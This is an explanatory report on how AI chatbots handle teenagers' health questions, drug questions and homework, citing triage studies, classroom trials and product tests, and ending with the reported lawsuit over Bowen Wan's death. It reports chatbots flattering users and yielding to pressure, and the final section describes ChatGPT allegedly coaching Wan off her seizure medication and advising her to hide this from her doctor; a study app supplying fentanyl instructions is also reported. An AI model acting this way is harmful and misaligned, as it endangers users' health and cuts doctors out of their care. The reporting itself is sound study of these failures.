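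The over-triage was fairly mild. ChatGPT Health sent none of the non-urgent patients to an emergency department, and its advice was mostly to book an appointment. Even so, a teenager who is told to see a doctor about every sore throat may ignore that advice when it matters.

The 52% figure needs more caution because the 64 emergency responses cover only two illnesses. These are the asthma attack, which accounts for 28 of the 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body has too little insulin.

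Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, argue that the test's format produced much of the error. The original prompts required ChatGPT Health to answer with one of four letters and not to ask questions. The researchers gave the same four emergency cases to six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. With the original prompts, 17% of the answers were not urgent enough. When they reworded the cases as a patient might and let the models answer freely, the figure rose to 50%. It fell to 21% when the models had to answer the reworded cases with one letter.

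Every free-text answer that counted as an error still recommended seeing a doctor soon. A typical reply about ketoacidosis advised the patient to check his blood sugar and ketones, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't check. That reply was scored in the 24–48 hour category. A doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers rated 20 of 23 as safe and didn't agree that the asthma case had to count as an emergency.

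This is a good reason not to quote 52% as the rate at which chatbots miss emergencies, but it is less reassuring when the patient is a teenager who is alone. "Go to hospital if your blood sugar is high" works for someone who knows he has diabetes and has a meter, but a girl with new, undiagnosed diabetes has no meter to check. The asthma advice also works only if someone notices when the attack gets worse. The stricter standard is therefore better for a young person who is alone.

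Newer models still miss some emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested three chatbots through their ordinary websites in July 2026, using 150 questions about breathing and lung disease. For the 50 questions that described an emergency, ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough in 8% of cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. The questions were not specific to young people, and many concerned conditions of later life, such as lung cancer.

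Xiao and colleagues also asked every question twice, in separate conversations. The two answers differed enough to change what a patient might do for 6% of questions with ChatGPT, 11% with Gemini and 15% with Grok. A parent who tries a question on a chatbot can't assume that their child will get the same answer.

A chatbot's stated confidence also doesn't show which answers to doubt. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), researchers asked the chatbots to rate their confidence in each decision. About 96% of the ratings were "high", including those for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots failed to treat as emergencies.

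Other people's opinions can shift the advice too. In the 30 cases where the doctors accepted either of two levels, Ramaswamy and colleagues sometimes added a remark that the problem was minor or a false alarm, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious". ChatGPT Health changed its recommendation in 13.3% of responses with such a remark, compared with 3.3% without one. The effect was small, since nearly all the changed answers were still acceptable, but teenagers often hear from friends or a sports coach that they are overreacting.

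When two levels of urgency both seem reasonable, an AI coach should recommend the more urgent one for a minor. But in cases where the doctors would have accepted either the emergency department or a visit within 48 hours, ChatGPT Health recommended the less urgent option 73% of the time.

### Advice that is safe without an examination

If the problem isn't urgent, the coach can explain likely causes, suggest rest or fluids, and help the young person prepare for an appointment. It shouldn't tell them to start, stop or replace a medicine, or to make a drastic change to their diet.

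A 60-year-old man made such a change after reading that table salt was bad for him. According to *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (Illingworth, 2026), he wanted to remove chloride from his diet and read in ChatGPT that bromide could replace it. He had studied nutrition at college and decided to experiment on himself, replacing salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide for three months. He arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and within a day he was hallucinating. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 230 times the upper limit of the normal range (7.3 mg per litre). He spent three weeks in hospital.

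Bromide can replace chloride in some chemical uses, such as treating hot tub water, so the statement could be true of those uses, but following it when cooking could poison someone. A coach that asked "What do you want to use it for?" would probably have prevented the harm. The case shows that this kind of error can put someone in hospital, but a single case can't show how often that happens.

In October 2026 Illingworth asked four chatbots the man's question and five common health questions. None suggested bromide. He judged the answers good, but found that the problem was now omissions, which a reader can't easily see.

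A chatbot can harm someone by leaving out a warning. For example, it might suggest a salt substitute made with potassium. That is fine for most people but dangerous for someone who has kidney disease or takes certain blood pressure medicines, because potassium can build up and disturb the heart. Users can check what the chatbot tells them, but they are unlikely to look up a warning they have never heard of. The chatbot should therefore ask about illnesses and medicines before suggesting even a supermarket product.

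### Doses that depend on age and weight

Many children's medicines have a dose that depends on body weight. For a liquid, the calculation is:

volume = dose per kilogram × weight in kilograms ÷ strength of the liquid

A language model can do this calculation easily, but the dose can be unsafe if the numbers are wrong or misread. If a teenager gives her weight in pounds and the model treats it as kilograms, the dose will be 2.2 times too high. If the family has bought a double-strength bottle, the usual spoonful contains twice as much medicine. For a heavy teenager, the formula can give more than the adult maximum, so the dose also has to be capped at that limit. For common medicines, following the age bands on the packet avoids many of these errors.

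An AI coach can still explain what "no more than four times in 24 hours" means, read the strength from a photo of the label, or list what the user has taken and when, so they can show a pharmacist. It should ask for the exact product, since brands often sell several under similar names. It should also ask the user's age, because some ordinary adult medicines are unsuitable for children. Aspirin, for example, can cause a rare but serious illness in children and younger teenagers. If the chatbot's advice differs from a prescription label, the user should follow the label and ring the pharmacist.

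Working out someone's dose of a prescription medicine comes close to prescribing, which licensing laws reserve for professionals. Stopping a medicine can be just as dangerous. For example, suddenly stopping epilepsy medication can cause seizures, and this is at issue in one lawsuit over a chatbot.

There is little research on how chatbots handle children's doses. Mount Sinai lists paediatric care and medication safety as areas for future research in *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*. Zolfaghari (2026) touches on doses in *Cross-Platform Evaluation of Large Language Model Safety in Pediatric Consultations*, which put 300 questions about children to three older open models to test how they answer anxious parents. Some questions came from real consultations, and a language model wrote others to include pressure, such as a parent who insists on a definite answer or can't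 afford a doctor.

On a 15-point scale, the models' average safety scores were between 0.05 and 1.19 points higher for questions with pressure than for the rest. But the two groups contained different questions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of pressure. The paper also gives two figures for the number of questions with pressure, 150 in its description of the test and 30 in its analysis. The clearest weakness was in nine questions about seizures, where a third of the answers gave a definite diagnosis.

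Two of the results are hard to use because software scored the answers by looking for keywords. It deducted points for any stated dose, so an answer that correctly repeated the dose on the packet would lose points, while dangerous advice without a number might not. It also counted none of the 900 answers as recognising an emergency, although the word "urgent" or "immediately" would have been enough. The models had instructions to send people to hospital in an emergency, and nearly all their answers recommended professional help, so the scoring is more likely to be at fault than the answers.

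### When to seek care, and from whom

Safety-netting is doctors' term for telling a patient which changes mean they need help, how soon they need it and where to get it. "See a doctor if you're worried" is weak because a teenager may not know what to worry about. "If you can't keep water down by this evening, you need to be seen tonight" is much better. The coach also has to name a service that exists where the user lives. In a UK experiment by Bean and colleagues, a model recommended part of a US phone number and Australia's emergency number in the same conversation.

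| How soon | Whom to contact | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Now | The emergency number and the nearest adult | Struggling to breathe |
| Now, even without symptoms | A poison service or the emergency number | Too many tablets, by accident or on purpose |
| Today | A doctor, urgent clinic or nurse phone line | Fever with worsening pain on one side of the stomach |
| This week | A doctor, school nurse or sexual health clinic | A late period |
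| If it doesn't clear up | A pharmacist | Mild hay fever |

Teenagers often want to know whether a doctor will tell their parents. The coach should explain that many doctors and clinics can see them in confidence, that the rules vary by country, and that they can ask about this before giving details.

How often a chatbot gets this step right depends heavily on the kind of product. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 chatbots with three invented teenagers. One was having suicidal thoughts, one had been sexually assaulted and one was using drugs or alcohol. Two paediatricians rated the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

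| | General assistants (30 conversations) | Companion bots (45 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate response | 83.3% | 22.2% |
| Recognised the need for more help | 90.0% | 40.0% |
| Named a specific resource | 73.3% | 11.1% |

Across all 75 conversations, 46.7% of the responses were appropriate. That average is low partly because 15 of the 25 chatbots were companions. The general assistants had a median of about 152 million visits a month, compared with 1.8 million for the companions, so a typical teenager was probably more likely to get an appropriate response than the average suggests.

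Some of the bad answers were cruel. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* quotes one chatbot's reply to the teenager who had been assaulted: "I fear your actions may have attracted unwanted attention." Blame like this could stop a victim from telling anyone else. Brewster notes that the researchers didn't compare the chatbots with clinicians, so the study can't show which would have done better. Each chatbot had only one conversation per scenario, and the companies have since changed many of these products. The gap between general assistants and companion chatbots is still large enough that a parent could reasonably let a teenager ask a general assistant health questions, but not a companion.

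### Questions about recreational drugs

A teenager may ask about drugs because of a school lesson, an upcoming party or a friend who is unconscious, so the coach should address a possible emergency first. If someone has taken something and is hard to wake, breathing slowly or oddly, turning blue or grey, having a seizure or very hot and confused, the user should call an ambulance at once. Loud snoring in someone who can't be woken may mean that their airway is partly blocked, so they shouldn't be left to "sleep it off". If the friend is breathing, the user should roll them onto their side, stay with them and tell the ambulance crew what the friend took. If the friend isn't breathing normally, the emergency call handler can explain what to do.

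Fear of the police or parents can delay a young person's call for an ambulance when a friend has taken drugs. Some places protect callers from certain drug charges, but the AI coach shouldn't promise this without knowing the local law. It can truthfully say that the ambulance crew needs to know what the friend took to treat them.

When nobody is in danger, the coach should answer frankly. It can explain that alcohol taken with opioids or sedatives can stop a person breathing, that a pill sold as one drug may contain another, and that drugs can interact with medicines for depression or ADHD. It should refuse to give amounts, combinations for a stronger effect or ways of hiding drug use, even with a warning.

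Some drug services discuss amounts with adults, because people who are going to take a drug anyway may come to less harm if they take less. That argument is reasonable, but it works poorly for a 15-year-old with a pill from a friend. Nobody in the conversation knows what the pill contains, so no amount is safe, and she may take a suggested amount as permission. The coach can still give her the services' advice that doesn't involve amounts, such as never taking drugs alone, and direct her to a confidential drug service for young people.

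There is little research on AI advice to young people about substance use. In Brewster and colleagues' study, 25 conversations were about substance use, and their ratings were about the same as those for the other two scenarios. The study doesn't compare different drugs, or curiosity about drugs with regular use.

### When AI diagnoses better than doctors

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study of its MAI-DxO system in Science. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system simulates a panel of medical experts, who first decide what to ask about the patient's history and what to look for in the physical exam. They then order tests, consider the results and order more if necessary, revising their ideas about the cause as they go.

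Microsoft's diagnostic tool MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis in 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, while doctors managed 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches, according to a Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). On a set of emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%. The lead is large, although the doctors were generalists, and in a hospital such difficult cases would usually go to specialists or a team.

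Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (April 2026) reported on a study in which an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on cases from a real emergency department. In one of these cases, the model found a history of lupus in the patient's records and correctly suspected that the disease had inflamed his heart.

These results weaken the argument that AI doesn't know enough medicine to advise anyone. But in both studies the model had information that a teenager's chatbot usually lacks. The OpenAI model had the patient's records, and MAI-DxO could order a simulated blood test and get an accurate result. A girl at home can't examine her own abdomen properly, and may decide not to mention the tablets she took. When Bean and colleagues replaced their human participants with simulated ones, the simulated users did better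 and only weakly predicted how real people would do. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that Microsoft's simulation did not establish what would happen to patients.

A chatbot can also identify an illness correctly and still give the wrong advice about what to do. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, the models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases but chose the right course of action in only 56.3%. In its errors with ketoacidosis, ChatGPT Health similarly identified the condition but advised waiting. For a teenager with severe stomach pain, getting to a hospital matters more at first than knowing the exact diagnosis, because doctors there can find the cause.

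Someone then has to act on the advice. In a hospital, a nurse notices if a patient gets worse, and a doctor can reject a bad suggestion from the AI. A teenager at home may close the app, fall asleep, or have no way of getting to a clinic. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at a Boston hospital, but staff will be close by, so even a good result wouldn't show that the system is safe for a 15-year-old using it alone.

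Consumer chatbots could still gather facts before settling on an answer, as the system does. With the boy whose chest was tight after football, a chatbot would first tell him to get help, then ask whether he can speak in full sentences.

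## Homework and study help

Bad homework help rarely causes serious physical harm. The usual harm is that a student learns something false, learns nothing or gets into trouble at school. Most of this is easy to put right, so an AI coach can answer schoolwork questions more freely than questions about medicines. Some harms last longer, though. A student who misses an exam deadline may have to wait a year, and one who never learns to rearrange an equation will struggle in every later maths and physics course.

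### What unsafe means for schoolwork

One risk is wrong or invented content. LSE's *Classroom AI apps expose children to porn site trackers* (2025) describes an audit of five AI tools used in education, in which chatbots sometimes confused fictional characters with real people. Current models rarely make mistakes in school algebra, but they can still get a detail wrong, such as a quotation from a novel, and a student who believes the error has no reason to look it up.

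Another risk is that the AI does the work and the student learns nothing. In Common Sense Media's August 2026 survey of US teenagers, 25% of those who used AI said they used its schoolwork answers unchanged, 31% rewrote them to sound like themselves, and 35% improved them with their own knowledge. A student can reword an answer without understanding it. In the same survey, 39% felt they were missing out on learning when they used AI to complete assignments, though 66% said it helped them understand their schoolwork.

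Using AI can also count as misconduct, depending on the school's rules, and some companies encourage it. The maker of one AI tool promised it would "knock out assignments" while students slept, then withdrew it in February 2026, apparently because of a trademark complaint, according to Times Higher Education's *Strange case of ‘Einstein AI’ spotlights chatbot concerns*. Fortune (2025) reports that AI use is hard to prove and that students worry they couldn't clear themselves if a teacher wrongly accused them. Software meant to detect AI writing doesn't resolve these disputes, because it also wrongly flags some students' own work.

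The last risk is bad guidance on courses and exams, which researchers seem to have barely studied. A chatbot might build a revision timetable around last year's syllabus or another exam board's set texts, and the student might not find out until the exam. The coach should ask for the exam board, the year and the official syllabus before planning any revision, and send the student to the school for deadlines and entry rules.

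### The Turkish experiment

Much of the worry about AI homework help goes back to an experiment at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023, in which Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-4 with nearly 1,000 maths students. They reported the results in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), which appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025.

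PsyPost reports that the students came from about 50 classrooms in grades 9 to 11 and took part in four 90-minute sessions. In each session, they first practised problems on a topic they had already covered, using their notes and textbook. One group also had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A second group had GPT Tutor, which followed guidance from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. A third group had no AI. All the students then took an exam without notes or AI.

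| Compared with students who had no AI | Practice, with AI | Exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

These differences are relative, so if the students without AI had averaged 60 out of 100 in the exam, a score 17% lower would be about 50.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that during practice, students with GPT Base often asked for the solution and copied it, but didn't think they had learned less. Students with GPT Tutor more often asked for help with a step or tried the problem themselves.

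GPT Tutor prevented most of the harm but didn't improve exam scores. A parent or teacher who saw only the practice marks would have thought the tool a huge success. GPT Tutor had both the teachers' guidance and a rule against giving answers, so the experiment can't show which of these features protected the students.

The 17% figure comes from one subject at one school. Students took the exam straight after the practice, so it doesn't measure how much they had forgotten a month later. Newer models make fewer mistakes in maths than GPT-4, but a student who copies a correct solution still hasn't practised solving the problem.

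### What later trials found

In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford updated their review of research on AI in schools. Their collection held 1,686 papers, and 52 of them met the team's standard for strong evidence of cause and effect. Of the 868 papers added since the previous review, 201 were randomised controlled trials or similar comparisons, but only 32 met that standard.

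The reviewers concluded that students are more likely to learn when they use AI to understand new material than when it produces work for them, although neither use has consistent effects. Much of the evidence comes from universities. These five trials from the review involved school students:

| Students | What the trial compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,423 in grades 7–8, Sierra Leone | Maths lessons with Google's Gemini for eight weeks, or ordinary lessons | Scores 0.258 standard deviations higher with Gemini |
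| 770 in high school, Taiwan | An AI tutor with exercises chosen for each student, or the same tutor with a fixed order | Scores 0.15 standard deviations higher with chosen exercises |
| 58 in high school, US | An AI-adapted textbook with quizzes and feedback, or a digital textbook | Higher scores with AI, both at once and 3–7 days later |
| 6,997 in grades 6–8, US | A maths practice platform with or without an AI tutor | No overall gain on a later test |
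| 344 aged 14–15, England | Studying two texts with a chatbot, with notes or with both | Worst understanding and recall with the chatbot alone |

A gain of 0.258 standard deviations would move an average student up about 10 places in a group of 100. In Sierra Leone, teachers set the goals, students worked in pairs, and the class discussed the work afterwards. The gain came from the whole lesson, so a student working alone with Gemini might not get it. Students who were already better at maths gained more. In Taiwan, both groups had the AI tutor, so that trial shows the value of choosing the right next exercise.

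The US trial of 6,997 students is the closest to ordinary homework. The AI tutor gave hints and explanations, but it slowed students down and they answered fewer questions. It did help with one practised item when students had to get three answers right in a row before moving on. This suggests software should explain a problem and also make students show they can do it.

The English students preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful than taking notes, although they learned least from it. Like the Turkish students, they judged their own learning poorly. Their chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, an even older model than GPT-4, but whatever the model, taking notes would still make a student decide what matters in a text.

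Trials with adults show that general chatbots can help too. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 US undergraduates learned about an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, with or without AI. Those with AI scored higher on a test taken without it, and a smaller gain remained a week later. They spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information. The gains lasted for students who used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. But students chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more interested in the topic.

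But Walker and colleagues also describe a trial in which an AI gave 199 US college students feedback on work they had submitted. Those who immediately received the correct answer with an explanation did better on a later test than those who first got encouragement and hints. Students may learn more from an answer when they have already tried the problem themselves, which could explain why the Turkish result was so different.

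Few trials follow students for long. In one that did, 85 Brazilian business students used either ChatGPT or traditional resources to prepare a presentation. The ChatGPT group reported spending 3.2 hours on it, compared with 5.8 hours for the other group, and did worse on a surprise test 45 days later. The shorter study time may account for much of the difference in scores. Nobody yet knows whether students who use AI to learn keep their gains for a school year.

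### What students do when nobody is watching

Researchers running a trial decide which tool students get and often how they use it, but a student at home can paste the question into a chatbot. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Cosyn and Kurd-Misto, 2026) looked for signs of such pasting in 3.2 million records from ALEKS, an online maths program. It compared word problems, which are easy to paste, with interactive graph problems, which are not.

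In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems fell by 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school, with no detectable change in Grade 5. Better understanding probably doesn't explain the drop, because Walker and colleagues report from the ALEKS data that the odds of a correct answer on supervised tests fell by about 25% for word problems relative to graph problems. That would lower a student's chance of getting a problem right from 80% to 75%.

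Cosyn and Kurd-Misto work for McGraw Hill, which sells ALEKS, and their data don't show which students used a chatbot. Still, study time fell except among the youngest children, and test results were weaker, which fits copying better than faster learning.

Companies have responded with study modes that give hints. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* reports tests of one such mode between July and September 2026. The mode usually guided the tester through the problem, but it often also offered a "Show me the answer" button, which appeared in 43% of responses on a 13-year-old's account and 90% on a 17-year-old's. Parents can set hours when new chats start in study mode, but a teenager can leave it by deleting "@study" from a message.

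In 80 tests with study mode off, ChatGPT suggested using it 91% of the time but completed the assignment every time. Before the teen version launched, it completed the assignment about 80% of the time. A locked study mode wouldn't solve the whole problem, since a student can open another chatbot. A better button might show the answer only after the student types an attempt. This would take honest students little time and give the AI coach something to correct.

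### One equation, three kinds of help

Suppose a 14-year-old has to solve 5(x − 2) = 3x + 8. She writes 5x − 2 = 3x + 8, then 2x = 10, and gets x = 5. Her mistake is in the first step, where she multiplied x by 5 but not the 2. An AI coach could help her in three ways:

| Help | What the coach writes | What is left for her to do |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | "5x − 10 = 3x + 8, so 2x = 18 and x = 9." | Copy it, or compare it with her own work |
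| Hint | "Look at your first line again. The 5 multiplies everything in the bracket." | Expand the bracket correctly and solve the equation |
| Question back | "What does each side come to if you put x = 5 into the original equation?" | Discover that her answer is wrong, find the mistake and solve the equation again |

If she answers the question, she gets 15 on the left and 23 on the right, so she knows that x = 5 is wrong. She also has a way to check her answer to any equation, including one in an exam. But if she doesn't know how brackets work, she won't learn it from the question, and more questions would just frustrate her.

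The hint directly addresses her mistake, but it also shows her which line went wrong, and finding that line was the hardest part. She may correct this equation and make the same mistake tomorrow.

The full answer leaves her the least to do, but it can still help if she has tried the problem first. She can then compare it with her own work, see that −2 should have been −10, and ask why.

A coach could therefore start with the question, give the hint if she is still stuck, and then show a full solution to a similar equation. If she is still lost, she may have missed an earlier lesson. The coach should then go back to 5 × (7 − 2) and suggest that she show her teacher the mistake.

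### A procedure for students

The steps below suit most homework. They draw on the trials above, but no trial has tested them together.

1. **Attempt it first.** Even a wrong first line gives the coach something to work on. The evidence for this step is mixed. Walker and colleagues describe a trial with 97 US graduate students in which having to try before getting AI help made no significant difference to a later test. In another small trial, undergraduates who had to answer first rated the AI as less credible than those with unrestricted access did. This could make them readier to question a wrong answer.

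2. **Ask for a hint.** A chatbot will often give the full solution unless the student asks it not to. A useful request is: "Here is my attempt. Don't solve it. Tell me which line to look at again."

3. **Explain it back.** The student should close the chat and write down why the step works, in her own words. "The 5 multiplies the whole bracket because there are five lots of x − 2" shows that she understands. "You have to expand it properly" does not. She can then ask the coach whether her explanation has a gap.

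4. **Check against a source.** In algebra, she can put the answer back into the equation. With x = 9, both sides come to 35. In history or biology she needs the textbook, her class notes or the original document. Asking a second chatbot is a weaker check, because it may repeat the same mistake.

5. **Do a similar problem without AI.** She could try 4(x − 3) = 2x + 2, where the answer is 7. This is the most important step, because the Turkish students' practice marks gave no idea of how they would do alone. If she gets it wrong, she should go back to the hint.

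For an essay, a student first has to find out what her school allows, since some schools ban AI use altogether. If AI is allowed, she can write her own argument and outline, then ask the coach for the best objection to the argument. She should write the paragraphs with the chat closed, then ask for comments on the draft. If she keeps her early drafts and a note of what the AI contributed, she can show them to a teacher who doubts that the work is hers.

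The procedure is slow, and students won't follow all of it for 20 easy questions. A student who already understands the topic can skip to checking her answers. A student who is completely stuck late at night, with no adult who can help with algebra, is better off getting a full explanation than leaving the work undone.

AI can write good explanations for such a student. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly assigned 274 people working on maths problems to receive help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. Learning gains from ChatGPT's help and the tutors' help did not differ significantly. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) also reports good results from a trial in British schools, in which human tutors checked the AI's messages before students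 saw them.

### AI answers in Google search

A student who checks a chatbot's answer on Google will often find another AI answer, called an AI Overview, at the top of the page. Google Search also includes AI Mode, a chatbot that accepts photos and files. Common Sense Media's *Google Search* (2026) reports more than 2,600 tests of the two features between 19 May and 1 July 2026, using accounts for children aged 11 and 15. Common Sense Media gave them its worst rating, "Unacceptable Risk".

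The testers gave AI Mode 180 assignments, half of them maths problem sets and half humanities essays. Every time, it produced work that a student could hand in. The test did not measure how many children ask AI Mode to do this.

Accuracy was better, with at least adequate answers to 92% of the history questions. However, 43% of the history questions that were repeated word for word got answers that differed in important ways, such as accuracy, depth or point of view. Two different answers can both be right, but a student who searches once may get the shallower one and not know it.

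Questions based on a false assumption caused more trouble. AI Mode corrected the assumption about 80% of the time, and AI Overview only about half the time. When a tester asked about a nonexistent Supreme Court ruling on student data privacy, AI Overview described a unanimous decision and named a defendant. Students often misremember what they are asking about, so it is safer for them to search "Did the court rule on this?" than "What did the court rule?"

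An answer can be wrong even when it links to sources. The testers checked over 2,100 links and found that 29% led to sites such as Facebook, Reddit and YouTube, where the content may be unchecked. Only about 30% led to high-quality sources such as universities and government agencies. Even a good source may not support the sentence above the link, because the software combines several pages into one answer. To check a fact, a student has to open the linked page and find it there.

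Google rejected Common Sense Media's assessment. Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026) quotes a Google spokesperson who said the assessment used "a narrow set of ambiguous and contrived queries" that didn't reflect how people search. Google also said it couldn't reproduce the findings and that parents can turn off search entirely. Axios notes that Common Sense Media receives money from Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, though the group says its funders have no role in testing or scoring. The group also gave OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens its worst rating.

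Google's objection is partly valid for the questions about invented events, which the testers wrote to mislead the software, but it is weak for the homework results because a maths problem set is what a 13-year-old might upload. A more important limitation is that the testers used consumer accounts, as The Next Web points out. Google's school accounts may behave differently, so a school should try a few of its own assignments on a pupil's account.

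Common Sense Media found no setting that lets parents or schools turn off AI answers in Google Search. Students can choose to see only web links, according to Axios, and this is a good habit when they are searching to check what an AI told them.

### When a study app gets other questions

Students also ask study apps about topics other than schoolwork. Grace (2025), in *AI and Kids*, summarises a May 2025 Forbes investigation of SchoolGPT, a homework chatbot from the company Knowunity. SchoolGPT gave Forbes instructions, including temperatures and timings, for making fentanyl, an opioid that can kill in tiny amounts. It also recommended dieting that resembled an eating disorder.

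Knowunity's chief executive, Benedict Kurz, said the company was "already at work to exclude" such answers. He invited Forbes to test the chatbot again, and it no longer gave those answers. The company quickly fixed the answers a journalist had found, but that doesn't show how the app would handle a question about laxatives or sleeping pills that nobody had reported.

Google's AI Mode made a similar mistake in the middle of a study session. When a tester using the 15-year-old's account mentioned celebrating with cannabis, it treated this as a matter of timing and advised saving the cannabis as a reward for after the next day's test. MagicSchool, a classroom tool in LSE's audit, sometimes gave US helpline numbers to children in the UK who reported bullying or suicidal thoughts.

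A study app therefore needs the same safeguards for health, food and drugs as a general chatbot. Blocking all words related to these topics would be a mistake, because they also come up in lessons. If a biology student asks how opioids slow breathing, the app should explain it, but it should refuse to tell her how to make one. If she writes that she has taken some of her brother's tablets to stay awake for revision, the app should stop the lesson and send her to a poison service and an adult.

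## Coaching that runs for weeks

Most safety tests of chatbots use a single question or a short conversation. But a young person who is training for a race or changing her diet may return to the same AI coach every day for a month or more. Each answer builds on the ones before it, and the advice can gradually become unsafe.

### How advice drifts

Suppose a 15-year-old girl tells a chatbot that she has become lazy and wants to get fit for the athletics season. The chatbot writes a sensible plan with three short runs a week. But what she calls laziness may be tiredness from illness or eating too little. The chatbot has only her account, so it will tend to treat laziness as the problem to solve.

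A week later she asks for more, since she managed all three runs. The model now starts from its own plan and assesses whether she can do slightly more than last week, rather than how much she should run. She nearly always can. If she adds 15 minutes a week, no single step looks large, but after eight weeks she is running two hours a week more than at the start.

Meanwhile, the warnings become rarer. The first answer included advice to stop if a bone hurt in one spot, but repeating this every day would be tedious. In a very long chat, the software may also shorten or drop the oldest messages to make room for new ones, which can remove both the warning and what she said about her asthma on the first day.

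In the fifth week her times get worse and her shin hurts. A model that has accepted her view that laziness is the problem may encourage her to push on, because it takes the bad week as a sign that she needs to try harder. If she had described the same pain in her first message, it would probably have told her to rest and see a doctor.

The chatbot can't see her limp, as a human running coach might have, and her parents may not know she has a training plan. RAND found that most young people who used chatbots for emotional support had told nobody about it.

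### Why models tend to agree

Sycophancy makes this drift more likely, and training a chatbot on people's approval can make it sycophantic. In one common method, raters compare two answers to the same message and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices and scores new answers. Training then makes the chatbot more likely to give high-scoring answers. Raters can't always tell which advice is right, and agreement is pleasant to read, so they may choose the agreeable answer a little too often.

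Training can turn that small preference into a strong habit in the model. As an illustration, suppose that 60% of the time, raters prefer an answer that approves of the user's plan over one that objects, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Suppose also that the model was equally likely to approve or object before training. In a standard version of the method, the odds of approval after training are 1.5 to the power *k*, where *k* is how strongly the training favours high scores. If *k* is 5, the odds are about 7.6 to 1, so the model approves 88% of the time.

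User ratings can also miss harms from coaching that develop slowly, because a user gives a running plan a thumbs-up within seconds of reading it, while a stress fracture takes weeks to develop. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT more flattering to users, and later said that a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Developers can reduce the problem by having experts rate answers and testing for sycophancy before release.

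A user's persistence can also change a model's answer during a conversation. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a study of harmful patterns in AI conversations, cites research in which models under sustained pressure often adopted the user's view. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) reports that models lost conviction in their first answer when users kept exploring other explanations, even without arguing. The models also became worse at recognising the correct explanation when a user proposed it, so the problem is not only that they agree too readily. If a girl asks on five evenings whether her shin pain could just be tight muscles, the model may eventually agree.

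### The death of Bowen Wan

Bowen Wan, a software engineer in Seattle who had epilepsy, died on 12 February 2026, aged 31. In October her parents sued OpenAI in a California state court, alleging that ChatGPT had in effect practised medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. The account below relies on other news outlets' reports of the lawsuit and of chat logs described by the New York Times.

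*Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes how Wan came to rely on the chatbot. Around 2021 her medicines began to work less well, and she had seizures almost daily. She took disability leave from Amazon and mostly stayed at home, afraid of having a seizure in public. She started using ChatGPT in 2023 and told it that she saw it "as a friend". By 2025 she and the chatbot were exchanging more than 1,500 messages a week.

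At first ChatGPT helped her write to her doctor to ask for a lower antidepressant dose. Later she asked whether they could cut the pills without telling the doctor. ChatGPT reportedly replied, "yes, you can absolutely do that", and called this a common "self-initiated dosage adjustment" that some doctors tacitly allow, especially for patients like her. Several medical professionals told the New York Times that they had never heard the term.

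Amazon laid Wan off in late 2025. She was having trouble with her memory and speech and feared this would stop her finding another job, so she asked ChatGPT to help her reduce her dose of lamotrigine, which she took to prevent seizures. KIRO 7's *Seattle woman’s family sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT coached her off medication* (2026) reports the lawsuit's claim that she followed a schedule made with the chatbot and went from her usual dose to none in about 25 days. No doctor had recommended it.

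The lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT later sped up the reductions, according to WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026). As the dose fell, Wan had seizures and other symptoms, which ChatGPT allegedly described as part of recovery. At one point it allegedly advised her not to tell her doctor about the plan. In the logs, she raised concerns about the reduction at least 158 times. ChatGPT occasionally told her to talk to her doctors and trust them, but mostly it did not.

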